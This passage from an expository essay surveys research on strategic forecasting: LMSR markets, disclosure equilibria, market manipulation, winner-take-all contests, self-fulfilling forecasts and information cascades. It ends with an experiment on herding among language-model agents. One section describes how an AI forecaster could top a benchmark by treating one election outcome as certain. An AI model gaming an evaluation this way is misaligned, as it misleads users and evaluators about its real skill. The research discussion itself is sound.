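Chen and colleagues show that when Alice's and Bob's evidence is unconditionally independent and the market opens at the correct prior, Bob earns least under the LMSR if Alice doesn't move the price. Suppose she plans to report 40% with some evidence and 60% with other evidence. If she replaces some of these reports with 50%, Bob learns less, and his expected profit falls because relative entropy is convex. She can keep improving the plan this way until she always gives the same report. That report must be the opening price, because otherwise Bob could profit just by moving the price back.

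Honesty is therefore not an equilibrium in a market of this kind with a finite number of trades. Chen and colleagues also find that, with infinitely many trades, no equilibrium reveals all the information in a finite number of them.

They left open whether the finite market has an equilibrium. Gao, Zhang and Chen, in *What You Jointly Know Determines How You Act*, prove that it does and describe all its equilibria. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol have their last turns in that order. Alice may reveal her evidence at any time up to her last turn. Bob reveals nothing until Alice has finished, and Carol reveals nothing until Bob has finished. Gao and colleagues expect similar behaviour if traders choose when to trade. With three traders and ten time slots, they would expect nobody to reveal anything in the first seven.

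This changes the analysis of the two-coin game, where Alice sometimes bluffed because she couldn't stay silent. If the market opens at 25% and she can leave it there, silence is better for her than honesty or bluffing. Bob expects to earn 0.35 if she is honest, at least 0.25 in the bluffing equilibrium and 0.22 if she stays silent.

Some evidence suggests that people behave as the theory predicts. Jian and Sami ran laboratory markets in 2010 with both kinds of independent evidence. According to Gao and colleagues, the results confirmed the predicted strategies when everyone knew the order of trading in advance. Knowing the order matters because traders who don't know whether they will get another turn can't count on profiting from silence.

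### Partial disclosure

Much real evidence is neither conditionally nor unconditionally independent. Gao and colleagues examine such cases in the Alice-Bob-Alice game under the LMSR, when Alice has only two possible signals. They find that her equilibrium strategy can only be full honesty, complete silence or one kind of mixture.

In the mixture, she always gives the same report after one signal, and after the other she sometimes gives that report and sometimes tells the truth. Suppose her evidence is equally likely to leave her believing that the launch has an 80% or a 20% chance of being on time. After bad news, she might always report 35%. After good news, she might report 80% two-thirds of the time and 35% the rest. She understates bad news and sometimes conceals good news, but she never reports anything more extreme than she believes. When she says 35%, the launch is on time 35% of the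 time.

Gao and colleagues didn't prove that this game always has an equilibrium. Anunrojwong and colleagues' result about the game with advance commitment comes close to proving it for sufficiently smooth scoring rules. They credit that game to Kong and Schoenebeck's *Optimizing Bayesian Information Revelation Strategy in Prediction Markets* (2018), which gave an efficient method for approximating the committing forecaster's best plan when she has few possible signals.

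Anunrojwong and colleagues treat Alice's choice as a problem of Bayesian persuasion, in which a sender decides what evidence to disclose to influence someone's decision. In the forecasting version, Alice is persuading not Bob but an imaginary decision-maker whose payoffs match the scoring rule and who also learns what Bob knows. She chooses the disclosure that makes Bob's evidence least useful to this decision-maker.

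This approach simplifies Kong and Schoenebeck's method and extends it to more scoring rules. It also gives an exact method when Bob has few possible signals and the scoring rule corresponds to a choice among a limited number of actions. This method finds the best plan with linear programming, so it can also test whether two people's pieces of evidence are strong substitutes, strong complements or neither. Anunrojwong and colleagues leave the general case unsolved.

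A forecaster can sometimes do best by revealing only part of her evidence. In one of Chen and Waggoner's examples, Alice and Bob share one bit that answers half of a question. Each also holds a private bit, and the two private bits together answer the other half. Alice should keep her private bit to herself but reveal the shared bit at once, because Bob would otherwise collect the reward for it.

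### Normally distributed signals

Ban derives the exact conditions under which honesty is the best policy when Alice and Bob predict a quantity from readings with normally distributed errors. The correlation between their errors is ρ. In the simplest case, the readings are equally accurate, there is no prior information, and scoring uses the log rule. The precision of one reading (one divided by its variance) is τ.

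If Alice shifts her first report by *c*, she lowers its expected score by τ*c*²/2. Bob gives the two readings equal weight, so his forecast shifts by *c*/2. The combined precision is 2τ/(1 + ρ), so this shift lowers his expected score by τ*c*²/(4(1 + ρ)), and Alice gains that amount on her second turn. Her gain exceeds her loss exactly when the correlation ρ is below −1/2, so honesty is her best policy when ρ is −1/2 or higher.

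Readings with a strongly negative correlation are complements. When Alice's is too high, Bob's is usually too low, so the two together are far more accurate than either alone.

For the general case, write τ_A and τ_B for the precision of Alice's and Bob's readings and τ_C for that of the prior they share. Honesty is Alice's best response to an honest, trusting Bob if and only if

(1 − ρ²)²(1 + τ_C/τ_B) ≥ (ρ² + τ_C/τ_A)(√(τ_A/τ_B) − ρ)².

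The table shows what this means with no prior information. "Typical error" is the standard deviation of a reading.

| Bob's typical error | Correlations at which Alice is honest |
|---|---|
| Half of Alice's | −0.59 to 0.84 |
| The same as Alice's | −0.50 and above |
| Twice Alice's | −0.37 to 0.50 |

In the last row, the correlation would be 0.50 if Bob's reading were just a noisier copy of Alice's, and he should then ignore it. Above 0.50, his reading mostly repeats her error, but larger, so his best forecast subtracts part of his own reading. Suppose a misleading headline makes Alice's estimate 5 units too high and Bob's 10 units too high. If he knows that he overreacts twice as much as she does, he can correct the error by doubling her figure and subtracting his own. But then each unit Alice adds to her report raises his forecast by two.

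A shared prior makes honesty harder to sustain when errors are negatively correlated. With equally accurate readings, the lowest correlation at which Alice is honest rises from −0.50 to −0.27 if the prior is as precise as one reading. This threshold approaches zero as the prior becomes more precise.

Under the Brier rule, a large enough lie always makes money in this model, but Ban finds that small lies lose money when ρ is between zero and the ratio of Alice's typical error to Bob's. That range depends on a formula that scales the normal density incorrectly. With the correct scaling, and if Alice's and Bob's readings are equally accurate, small lies lose money whenever ρ is above about −0.21. The correction doesn't change the finding about large lies.

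### Exaggeration or silence?

Most of these results predict that forecasters will withhold information. They stay silent when their information is complementary, and give vague or partly random reports when it falls between the two extremes. Reports in an LMSR equilibrium are right on average, so a forecaster who overstates some beliefs must understate others to match.

Alice gains by exaggerating when Bob takes her report at face value and doesn't know how strong her evidence is, as in the launch example under the Brier rule. Ban's results for normal signals also assume a trusting Bob. When the log rule fails to make honesty best in that setting, Alice gains as much from a report that is too low as from one that is too high by the same amount, so exaggeration has no special advantage. She also gains more from larger lies. Honesty therefore isn't an equilibrium, but the results don't show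 that Alice could keep telling huge lies once Bob caught on.

So the theory predicts that forecasters who understand one another will withhold information, and it allows for persistent exaggeration when the followers are naive. A calibration test would not detect the withholding.

### Why prices can still end up right

Ostrovsky's *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders* (2012) seems to suggest the opposite. As Gao and colleagues summarise it, Ostrovsky studied markets with infinitely many trades and a finite number of risk-neutral traders, and found a condition under which the price converges to the forecast that uses everyone's information. Under that condition, this happens in every equilibrium, even when traders act strategically along the way.

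The condition is that the security is separable, which means that whatever beliefs traders start with, they can't all agree on a price that pooling their evidence would change. The connector question isn't separable. If both types are equally likely, Alice and Bob agree on 50%, even though their pooled evidence would reveal the answer. The question of whether two coins both show heads is separable. Anyone who sees tails knows the answer is no, so Alice and Bob can agree on a price only if it is already right.

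Ostrovsky's theorem describes the price only as trading approaches its end, so it doesn't limit how long Alice waits or how misleading her first report is. In the finite LMSR markets that Gao and colleagues study, the final price also reflects all the evidence because traders are honest on their last turn, but they may reveal nothing before then. A good final price does little to help someone who has to act on an early one, or a forecaster who reports only once, in the middle of the sequence.

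### What AI forecasters probably know about each other's evidence

None of these papers studied AI forecasters, so applying their results to AI is an inference. Models that learned from similar text and search the same news sites probably share much of their evidence. Under the log rule, this overlap should encourage honesty between equally accurate forecasters. If Bob has read the same article as Alice, his evidence adds nothing to an honest report from her, but if she waits, he will collect the reward for that evidence.

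Specialisation could have the opposite effect. Suppose one agent studies a company's suppliers and another studies its regulators, and the launch needs both to go well. Their evidence is more like the connectors than like two readings of one fact. If the agents traded for their own accounts, each would have a reason to let the other trade first.

Sudden news may also give forecasters a chance to deceive each other. When stock analysts all receive the same surprise, such as an earnings warning, Ban sees "great scope for deception" until the price settles. The first analyst to respond could mislead the others about how bad the news is. But Ban points out that distorting information works only until others discover that information themselves, and AI agents that watch the same sources may do so quickly.

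The assumption that everyone knows how their evidence is related probably fits AI forecasters worst. Ban gives the example of two forecasters who rely on the same paper, neither knowing that the other has read it. Suppose Alice and Bob both estimate 80% based on the same article, but Bob thinks his evidence is separate from hers. If Alice honestly reports 80%, Bob counts the article twice and moves the price to 94%.

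If Alice knows that she and Bob read the same article, she earns more by exaggerating, even under the LMSR. An honest first report earns her 0.193, and correcting Bob's 94% back to 80% earns another 0.115, for a total of 0.308. If she reports 95% and he believes her, he moves to 98.7%, and her total rises to 0.432. Higher first reports earn her still more, as long as she stops short of certainty. In the launch example, honesty was the best policy under the log rule because an exaggerated forecast was also a bad forecast of Bob's news. Here she already knows his news, so exaggerating doesn't carry that penalty.

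## What other rewards make overstated confidence pay?

In the games so far, Alice profits from exaggerating because she can trade again and correct Bob's mistake. She can also have reason to exaggerate when she reports only once. Someone may pay her according to what others come to believe, a contest may reward only the top forecaster, or her income may depend on her reputation. Sometimes her forecast also affects whether the event happens.

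### A stake in the market's forecast

People often set up prediction markets to inform decisions, and someone may then gain from the price itself. In 2005 and 2006, GE Energy let employees trade on ideas for new technology and gave research money to the ideas with the highest average price over the last five days. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2014) mention this case in *Market manipulation with outside incentives* and imagine another, in which a health agency uses a market's flu forecast to decide how much vaccine to buy. A vaccine maker could earn a little in that market by forecasting honestly, but it could sell more vaccine by pushing the forecast up.

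A risk-neutral trader who wants an event to happen has a reason to distort the forecast only if its income outside the market depends on the forecast. If a bad flu season would raise the vaccine maker's sales whatever the market predicted, the firm would still trade only to maximise its market profit.

In a model by Chen and colleagues, Alice makes one trade in an LMSR market, then Bob trades and the market closes. Alice also receives an outside payment that rises with the final price, and Bob knows this. In one of their examples, the payment equals the final price, and Alice believes the event is 64% likely if her evidence is good and 54% likely if it is bad. Whatever Bob's own evidence is, he will set the final price 0.1 higher if he thinks her evidence is good than if he thinks it is bad, so convincing him that it is good adds 0.1 to her payment.

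If Alice's evidence is bad, reporting 64% instead of 54% lowers her expected market profit by only 0.021, so she would lie if Bob believed her. Bob therefore can't trust a report of 64%, and Alice can't convince him with an honest report when her evidence is good.

She can convince him by reporting about 75%. With bad evidence, she would lose 0.1 by reporting that, as much as she could gain from it. With good evidence, she loses only 0.028, because 75% is closer to what she believes. In equilibrium, Alice reports 75% when she believes 64%, and 54% when she believes 54%. Bob works out her evidence from either number, and the final price is right. Chen and colleagues compare this to Michael Spence's model of the job market, in which able workers get an education to prove their ability, because getting one is easier for them than for others.

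So Alice exaggerates here without fooling Bob. Her 75% would mislead a reader who didn't know about her stake, because the event happens only 64% of the time when she says it. She also does no better than she would have done with an honest report if Bob could have checked her evidence. She loses 0.028 because he distrusts her, and he gains that amount as extra market profit.

This works only if Alice is willing to report at least as high a number with good evidence as with bad. Chen and colleagues prove that she always is when her evidence and Bob's are independent, as in this example, but they also describe a case where she isn't. With one choice of numbers, Alice believes 4% if her evidence is good and 2% if it is bad, and the event is certain if both she and Bob have good evidence. When her evidence is bad, Bob's is almost always good, so she could push him to 100% by pretending hers is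 good too, and would report up to 66% to do it. When her evidence is good, Bob's is almost always bad, so she has little to gain and wouldn't go above 12%. She would also report any number up to 12% with bad evidence, so no number she is willing to report can prove that her evidence is good.

The scoring rule also affects whether a forecaster can prove that her evidence is good. The log penalty has no upper limit, so a forecaster with bad evidence would always lose more from some reports than she could gain by faking them. The Brier penalty is limited, so there may be no such report. If the outside payment in the first example were three times as large, Alice could still prove her good evidence in an LMSR market by reporting about 86%. Under the Brier rule she couldn't, because with bad evidence she would gain 0.30 from convincing Bob and lose at most 0.29 from any report.

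Even when a revealing equilibrium exists, there are others in which Alice gives the same report whatever her evidence, so Bob learns nothing from it. Chen and colleagues argue that the revealing equilibria are more plausible, but they assume that Bob knows about Alice's stake. If he knows only that she might have one, and it is large enough, some information is always lost. With a stake and bad evidence, Alice can report 64%, just as she would with no stake and good evidence, and Bob can't tell the two cases apart.

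### A manipulator who doesn't mind losing money

Alice's report of 75% convinces Bob because she cares about her market profit. Huang and Shoham (2014), in *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, consider a manipulator who has no evidence and cares only about raising the final price. Their example is an assistant professor up for tenure who trades in a market on citations to the professor's own paper.

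The interesting case is when Bob isn't sure whether the first trader is a manipulator. If he knows that the trader is one, he ignores the trade. If he suspects nothing, the manipulator claims the strongest evidence that an honest trader could have, and Bob believes it.

Suppose the market opens at 50% and Bob has no evidence of his own. An honest first trader would be equally likely to report 5%, 20%, 80% or 95%, and Bob thinks the first trader has a one-in-five chance of being a manipulator. If manipulators always said 95%, Bob would discount that number to 72.5%. A manipulator could then do better by saying 80%, which Bob would still believe. In equilibrium, the manipulator says 95% four-fifths of the time and 80% the rest of the time, and Bob moves the price to 75% after either report.

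Huang and Shoham prove that equilibrium always takes this form. The manipulator picks at random among the strongest signals an honest trader might have, and never reports a number that no honest trader would report, because that would reveal the deception. The manipulation also harms honest traders. In the example, someone with real evidence for 95% can't raise Bob's estimate above 75%.

### Do these pushes last?

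Some early evidence suggested that markets resist manipulation. As Chen and colleagues describe it, a 2006 laboratory experiment by Hanson, Oprea and Porter gave participants different information about an asset's value and paid half of them extra if the median trading price was high. Those participants tried to push the price up, but it stayed as accurate as it would have been without them because the others were willing to trade at lower prices.

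*A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) argues that manipulators can make prices more accurate. In its model, a manipulator wants the price to be near some target, and other traders are uncertain what the target is. The average target has no effect on the price. The more the target varies, the more accurate the price can become, because informed traders earn more by trading against the manipulator, which leads more people to become informed. The blog post *Rah Price Manipulators* stresses that this claim is about markets where people expect manipulation and respond to it. A particular attempt at manipulation could still move the price if everyone else traded as before.

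Huang and Shoham point out that Hanson and Oprea's traders know the average and spread of the manipulator's possible targets, which makes it less surprising that they can correct for the average. Hanson and Oprea's result also doesn't cover market scoring rules. Some laboratory evidence, from Deck, Lin and Porter's *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (2011), challenges the view that prediction markets are robust to manipulation.

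The largest test took place on Manifold, a prediction site where traders then bet play money that they could convert into charitable donations. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, selected 817 of its markets and randomly chose whether to bet enough to raise each price by 5 percentage points, bet enough to lower it by 5 points, or not bet. Each bet cost at most the equivalent of $2. The bets carried no information, so a market that reflected only the evidence would have reversed the price changes.

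| Time after the bets | Gap between markets pushed up and markets pushed down |
|---|---|
| Immediately | about 10 points |
| 1 week | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points (5.9 in markets still open) |

Other traders undid about a quarter of the effect in the first week and then slowed down, even though automated programs that look for mispriced markets do much of the trading on Manifold. Rasooly and Rozzi attribute the slow reversal to traders learning from the price. Someone who would have guessed 50% but sees a price of 55% may conclude that an earlier trader knew something.

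Prices recovered faster in markets with more traders. In the first week, they moved 33% of the way back in markets with at least the median number of traders and 17% in the others. Where Metaculus had the same question, which gave traders another estimate to compare with, prices moved 47% of the way back, compared with 23% elsewhere. Both differences could be due to chance (p = 0.06 and 0.10), but they fit the explanation.

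Rasooly and Rozzi later pushed prices by 4 points in 110 Manifold markets that used a currency convertible into dollars. Those prices seemed to recover faster, but the gap had not closed six days later, when the data for the full sample ended. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that their results understate the problem, because a real manipulator could bet repeatedly in the same market. Very large pushes might fade faster, since traders would find them harder to believe.

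These results contradict the claim in a 2004 review by Wolfers and Zitzewitz that manipulation hardly affects prices except for a short time. An often-cited racetrack experiment by Camerer had also suggested this, because the effect of random bets on horses disappeared within about 20 minutes. But Camerer cancelled those bets after about 12 minutes, while Rasooly and Rozzi left theirs in place.

The conflict with Hanson and Oprea is smaller than it looks. Their traders expect manipulators, and participants in the 2006 laboratory market knew that some of the others wanted a high price. Manifold's traders had no particular reason to suspect manipulation, which is close to the case where Huang and Shoham's manipulator does the most damage. Hanson and Oprea also rely on profits to attract informed traders, but correcting a $2 bet in a market with 27 traders, the average in the experiment, earns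 very little.

A manipulator could keep most of a 5-point shift in a market's price while the market remained almost as accurate as before. If the price was right to begin with, moving it 5 percentage points raises its expected Brier penalty by only 0.05², or 0.0025. The shift may still be enough for someone whose funding or sales depend on the price.

Manipulation can also make people distrust good forecasts. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets*, ran experiments in which managers could use market prices to make decisions. The managers underused the information in the prices when the market had manipulators. Suspicion of manipulation also led to worse decisions, even when nobody was manipulating the market.

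### A prize for first place

Many forecasting contests give the prize to the entrant with the highest total score. Even with a proper scoring rule, the forecast most likely to win can differ from the one with the best expected score. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2025) credits Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) with first showing that competing for such a prize leads forecasters to exaggerate.

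A contest with one question shows why. Alice knows that the launch has an 80% chance of being on time. Bob has no evidence, so he puts the chance at 50%, and he doesn't know whether Alice's evidence favors an on-time launch. The forecaster whose report is closer to the outcome wins, and a coin toss settles ties. The table gives Alice's chance of winning.

| Alice's report | Bob honestly reports 50% | Bob picks 0% or 100% at random |
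|---|---|---|
| 80% (honest) | 80% | 50% |
| 100% | 80% | 65% |

If both are honest, Bob wins only when the launch is late. He does better by guessing the outcome and claiming certainty. A correct guess then beats Alice's 80%, so his chance of winning rises from 20% to 50%. Alice should then claim certainty too. She ties with Bob when he makes the same guess and wins 80% of the time when he makes the opposite one. Monroe and colleagues show that this is an equilibrium, with Alice winning 65% of the time.

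Honest reporting does worse against more rivals. If Alice faces nine people who all guess 0% or 100% at random, her honest 80% wins only if all nine are wrong, which happens once in 512 contests. By reporting 100%, she wins about 16% of the time. This works even if nobody believes her, since she only needs to finish ahead of her rivals.

Long contests can still reward misreported confidence, contrary to the common view that luck averages out and the problem disappears. Monroe and colleagues show this with a case in which the best forecaster should report less confidence than the evidence warrants. Alice knows the true probability of every event, which is always either 90% or 10%, while her rivals know nothing and always say 50%. If Alice is honest, she beats them on the Brier score, where lower is better, when more than 70% of the events go the way she thinks likelier. If she reports 70%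 and 30% instead, she needs only 60%, because each surprise adds 0.49 to her total instead of 0.81. Her expected lead shrinks, but she is less likely to lose through bad luck.

Monroe and colleagues prove that with 32 or more questions, if Alice's rivals are nearly honest, moving 20 points towards their forecasts is strictly better for her than staying within about 4 points of her beliefs on average. Adding questions therefore doesn't remove the incentive to hedge, but Alice gains very little from hedging. If her rivals always say 50%, the hedge raises her chance of winning from 98.1% to 99.7% with 11 questions, and from 99.92% to more than 99.99% with 32.

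Forecasters who are far behind in a short contest have the opposite incentive, to exaggerate, because they need their scores to vary more to have any chance of winning. This is less clear for long contests. Monroe and colleagues searched numerically for an exaggeration that would help the weaker forecaster when there are many questions and didn't find one.

They also prove that two forecasters will both be nearly honest if each is uncertain about the other's forecasts and thinks its own chance of winning is roughly between 20% and 80%. The score on any one question then has an almost linear effect on the chance of winning, so maximising that chance is nearly the same as maximising the expected score. If these conditions continue to hold as questions are added, the upper bound on the distortion on any single question shrinks in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the number of questions,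 so halving the bound takes 16 times as many questions.

In practice the conditions may stop holding first, because in a long contest a small difference in skill eventually decides the winner and leaves the weaker forecaster no realistic chance. The theorem also covers only two people. In a group of equally good forecasters, each has to beat the best score among all the others, and Monroe and colleagues expect this to bring back the incentive to exaggerate. They note that winners of real contests have admitted to exaggerating.

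### Benchmarks that reward a gamble

Exaggerated confidence is rewarded even more when many questions depend on the same event. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that this could distort comparisons between AI systems. Suppose a benchmark had asked in September 2024 about American politics in 2025. Many of the answers would have depended on who won the presidential election. An honest system would have averaged over both possible winners, but one built to top the leaderboard could have treated one candidate's victory as certain and adjusted all its other forecasts to match.

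They illustrate this with a series of coin flips. A hidden fair coin toss decides whether every flip has a two-thirds or a one-third chance of heads. One forecaster bets that the coins favour heads and always gives heads a 67% chance, another bets that they favour tails and always says 33%, and an honest one says 50%. Their average log scores per flip are as follows (higher is better).

| Forecaster | Coins favour heads | Coins favour tails | Average |
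|---|---|---|---|
| Always 67% | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |
| Always 33% | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 |
| Always 50% (honest) | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The honest forecaster has the best average, but almost never comes first if there are many flips, because one of the other two will have guessed right. Adding more questions doesn't help when they all depend on the same hidden event. Paleka and colleagues suggest testing systems over several separate periods, so that a lucky guess about one election can't decide the result.

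This can happen without any developer gambling deliberately. If a leaderboard compares many systems with different biases, the winner will probably be one whose bias happened to suit the period being scored. Its score will then overstate its skill, and users may choose it and other forecasters may follow it because of that score. In 2025, Paleka and colleagues thought it unclear whether language models were using such strategies, partly because the models often gave inconsistent answers to related questions. To bet everything on one candidate, a system has to favor that candidate consistently across related questions.

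They quote a human contest winner who estimated a set of predictions' chance of winning by dividing the probability that it was accurate by the number of competitors making similar predictions. By this estimate, a forecast that everyone shares has little chance of winning, even if it is accurate.

### Standing out as a professional

Professional forecasters may have the same reason to be different, because a client has little need to pay for a forecast that matches everyone else's. *Biased Surveys* (Gemmi and Valchev, 2023) summarises earlier theory in which forecasters competing for a winner-take-all reward exaggerate what sets them apart, while those worried about their reputation may copy the crowd.

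Suppose the latest consensus forecast for economic growth is 2% and a forecaster's own model predicts 3%. If both deserve equal weight, the honest forecast is 2.5%. A forecaster who wants to stand out might give too much weight to the model, which is private information, and publish 2.8%. One who is afraid of looking foolish might give too much weight to the consensus, which is public, and publish 2.2%.

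Gemmi and Valchev looked for these patterns in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which polls about 40 forecasters every quarter. They found that individuals react too strongly to their own information and too weakly to information that everyone has, such as the previous survey's average. This is what they would expect from people trying to stand out. The survey is anonymous, but Gemmi and Valchev present evidence that participants submit the same numbers they give publicly elsewhere.

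They also ran the same test on the internal forecasts of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and found neither overreaction nor underreaction. The Fed doesn't publish these forecasts for five years, so it has less reason to compete for attention.

This is suggestive, but Federal Reserve staff may differ from commercial forecasters in other ways. Someone who honestly trusted their own model too much would also react too strongly to it and too weakly to the consensus. Gemmi and Valchev also find that forecasters neglect the previous consensus even more than they neglect newly published economic data, although both are public. This fits deliberate distancing better, because the consensus is more useful to someone who wants to know what rivals are likely to say.

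A forecaster who exaggerates her difference from the crowd can understate or overstate her confidence, depending on the crowd's forecast. If Alice believes 85% and the crowd says 95%, she might say 75%, which understates her confidence. If the crowd says 75% instead, she might say 95%, which overstates it.

Exaggerating private information can also make the average forecast more accurate, even as it makes individual forecasts less accurate. Averaging tends to cancel the errors in forecasters' private information, but not an error in public information that they all use. Gemmi and Valchev estimate that strategic reporting makes the consensus 30% to 100% more precise than the average of the forecasters' true beliefs would be. Someone who reads only one forecast gets the exaggeration without this benefit. The benefit would also be smaller for a group of AI systems that share errors from the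 same training data.

### When a forecast changes the event

In all these examples, Alice's forecast changes what others believe or how she ranks, but not whether the event happens. If her forecast also affects the event, a proper scoring rule can reward exaggeration even without an outside payment, a prize or a second turn.

Suppose Alice publicly forecasts whether a product will launch on time, and a confident forecast makes that more likely, perhaps by persuading suppliers to commit. If she forecasts a probability of *p*, the chance of an on-time launch becomes 0.3 + 0.5*p*. A forecast of 60% is accurate, since the chance is then 60%, and its expected Brier penalty is 0.24. A forecast of 100% raises the chance to 80% and has an expected penalty of 0.20, so Alice scores better with a forecast she knows is too high. Its inaccuracy adds 0.04 to her expected penalty, but the outcome is also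 easier to predict, which subtracts 0.08.

In this example the expected Brier penalty is 0.30 − 0.1*p*, so any increase in her forecast lowers it. The log score only partly limits her overstatement. Her best report under it is about 82%, which gives the launch a 71% chance.

Forecasts also influence events when someone uses them to choose between options. Othman and Sandholm studied a decision-maker who asks an expert how likely each option is to succeed and then picks the one with the highest forecast. Chen and colleagues report that Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule gives the expert a strict incentive to be honest about every option. The basic difficulty is that nobody finds out whether the forecasts for the rejected options were right.

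For example, Alice might believe that one launch plan has an 80% chance of success and another has a 10% chance. If she reports this honestly, the company chooses the first plan and her expected Brier penalty is 0.16. If she says 5% for the first and 10% for the second, the company chooses the second and her expected penalty is 0.09. Her forecast for the chosen plan is honest, and her lie about the better plan is never scored. She doesn't care which plan succeeds and prefers the one whose result is easier to predict.

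Forecasters who directly control the outcome can cooperate at the market operator's expense. In *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly*, Chakraborty and Das (2014) let Alice and Bob trade in turn and then vote. The market pays according to the average of their votes, which is 0, ½ or 1. Bob may miss the trading, in which case he votes honestly.

Suppose an LMSR market opens at 50%, and Alice raises the price to *p* and will then vote yes. If Bob also votes yes, he can move the price to 100% and earn −ln *p*. If he votes no, the result is ½, and he can move the price back to 50% and earn −ln 2 − ½ ln *p* − ½ ln(1 − *p*). These amounts are equal when *p* is 80%. If Alice raises the price above that, Bob makes more money by voting no, and she loses money.

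When Bob is likely enough to trade, Alice therefore chooses exactly 80% if she expects his evidence to favour yes, and exactly 20% if she expects it to favour no. If she chooses 80%, Bob votes yes and they split the operator's 0.69, with 0.47 going to her and 0.22 to him. Under the Brier rule, she would choose 75% or 25% instead. Her forecast shows which way she expects Bob's evidence to point, but not how strong she thinks it is.

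Alice's price is again a true estimate of the result only if Bob is very unlikely to trade, because she then has to predict his honest vote. In one of Chakraborty and Das's examples, the market uses the Brier rule and Alice thinks there is a 75% chance that Bob's evidence favours yes. She abandons the honest estimate for the preset 75% once the chance that he will trade exceeds about 5%.

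## How far do AI systems follow confident reports from earlier ones?

In the launch example, Alice gained from exaggerating only because Bob believed her. Experiments can test whether AI systems rely on confident reports as readily as Bob did, but most so far have tested choices, opinions or quiz answers instead of probabilities.

Following an earlier report can be reasonable. On ForecastBench's market questions, most AI systems would have done at least as well by copying the market price they saw. Following becomes a mistake when forecasters give an earlier report more weight than the evidence behind it deserves.

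### How a cascade starts

In 1992, Banerjee and, separately, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch described how sensible people can end up ignoring their own evidence. In the resulting information cascade, later participants follow earlier ones regardless of what they privately know.

Suppose several people take turns predicting whether the product will launch on time. Both outcomes start out equally likely. Each person has one private signal that is right two-thirds of the time, and the signals are independent given the outcome. Everyone hears the earlier predictions but not the signals behind them. A favourable signal doubles the odds of an on-time launch, and an unfavourable one halves them.

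1. Alice has a favourable signal, which puts the chance at 67%, so she says "on time".
2. Bob works out her signal from her answer. If his own is favourable too, the odds are 4 to 1 (80%) and he says "on time". If it is unfavourable, the odds are even, and he goes with his own signal and says "late".
3. Suppose both have said "on time". Carol starts from 80%. Even an unfavourable signal only brings her down to 67%, so she says "on time" whatever her signal is.
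4. Dan knows that Carol would have said the same thing either way, so he learns nothing from her answer. He is in the position she was in and also says "on time", as does everyone after him.

A hundred people can agree in this way based on only two signals. The first two signals are both right four times in nine and both wrong once in nine. The rest of the time they split, and the process starts again with the next pair. A long line of people therefore settles on the wrong answer one time in five. If the hundred people pooled their signals and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than one time in a thousand.

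### Why probabilities tell more, and can mislead more

If people report probabilities, the cascade doesn't form. After two favourable reports, Carol reports 89% if her own signal is favourable and 67% if it is unfavourable. She would choose "on time" in either case, but Dan can infer her signal from the number. Evidence therefore keeps accumulating, and honest reports eventually outweigh misleading early signals.

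A forecaster can also exaggerate her evidence far more with a false probability than with a false choice. If Alice says only "on time", Bob credits her with one favourable signal, and one unfavourable signal of his own brings him back to even odds. If she says 95% and he doesn't know how strong her evidence could be, he treats her report as odds of 19 to 1, equivalent to more than four favourable signals. His own unfavourable signal then lowers his forecast only to 90%. If the launch is going to be late and everyone after Alice is honest, the forecast takes an average of 15 more reports to drop below 50%, compared with six after an honest report of 67%.

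As in the trading game, Bob can read Alice's 95% as 67% if he knows that nobody's evidence is more than two-thirds accurate. If the launch is going to be late and Alice reports the choice "on time", there is a 47% chance that the line of forecasters settles permanently on the wrong answer, whereas a long enough run of honest probabilities outweighs even a bad first number.

### Song recommendations by 168,480 agents

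Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, looked for cascades in large populations of AI agents that recommended songs. The agents didn't report probabilities, and no recommendation was right or wrong.

The October 2026 experiment adapts the 2006 Music Lab study by Salganik, Dodds and Watts. In that study, people could download unfamiliar songs in several separate online "worlds", some of which showed how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. Download counts started at zero in every world, so the researchers could see whether the same songs became hits each time.

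Hashemi and colleagues generated 48 new songs and tested 13 language models. Each agent had a persona with an age, a country and favourite genres. It saw the 48 titles, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each model, 1,440 agents did this without information about the others. Each of eight "weak influence" worlds had another 720 agents, who saw how many recommendations each song already had. Eight "strong influence" worlds of the same size also listed the most recommended songs first.

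| | Weak influence | Strong influence |
|---|---|---|
| Models' average divergence from independent choices, compared with humans' | about 9 times | about 4 times |
| Models for which the first 30 agents predicted later popularity better than the songs' own appeal did | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| Was this also true of humans? | No | Yes |
| Human worlds that moved back towards independent tastes | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
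| Correlation between a model's capability and its divergence | −0.55 | −0.85 |

Divergence is the relative entropy between the songs' shares of recommendations in an influence world and their shares among the independent agents. The ratio of the models' divergence to humans' divergence is lower under strong influence because people followed the crowd much more closely in that condition, not because the models followed it less.

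The choices of the first 30 agents, about 4% of a world, were partly luck. Yet they predicted what the other 690 would recommend better than the songs' appeal to independent agents did. Parallel worlds running the same model also produced different hits. By the original study's measure, models without a reasoning mode were more than twice as unpredictable as people. Reasoning models were only modestly more unpredictable than people on average, and three of the five were slightly less unpredictable than people under strong influence.

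Human crowds tended to recover from a bad start. Hashemi and colleagues split each world's history in half and checked whether later recommendations matched independent tastes more closely than earlier ones. Among people, the correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 under weak influence and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence. Among the models, it rose in some cases and fell in others, and the average change under strong influence was close to zero. The models might still have recovered in longer runs.

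More capable models herded less. Under strong influence, GPT-5 came close to the human level of divergence, while Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, diverged more than eight times as far. The best models of late 2026 are stronger than any of these 13 models, so they may herd even less. But even the less susceptible models did not reliably correct themselves.

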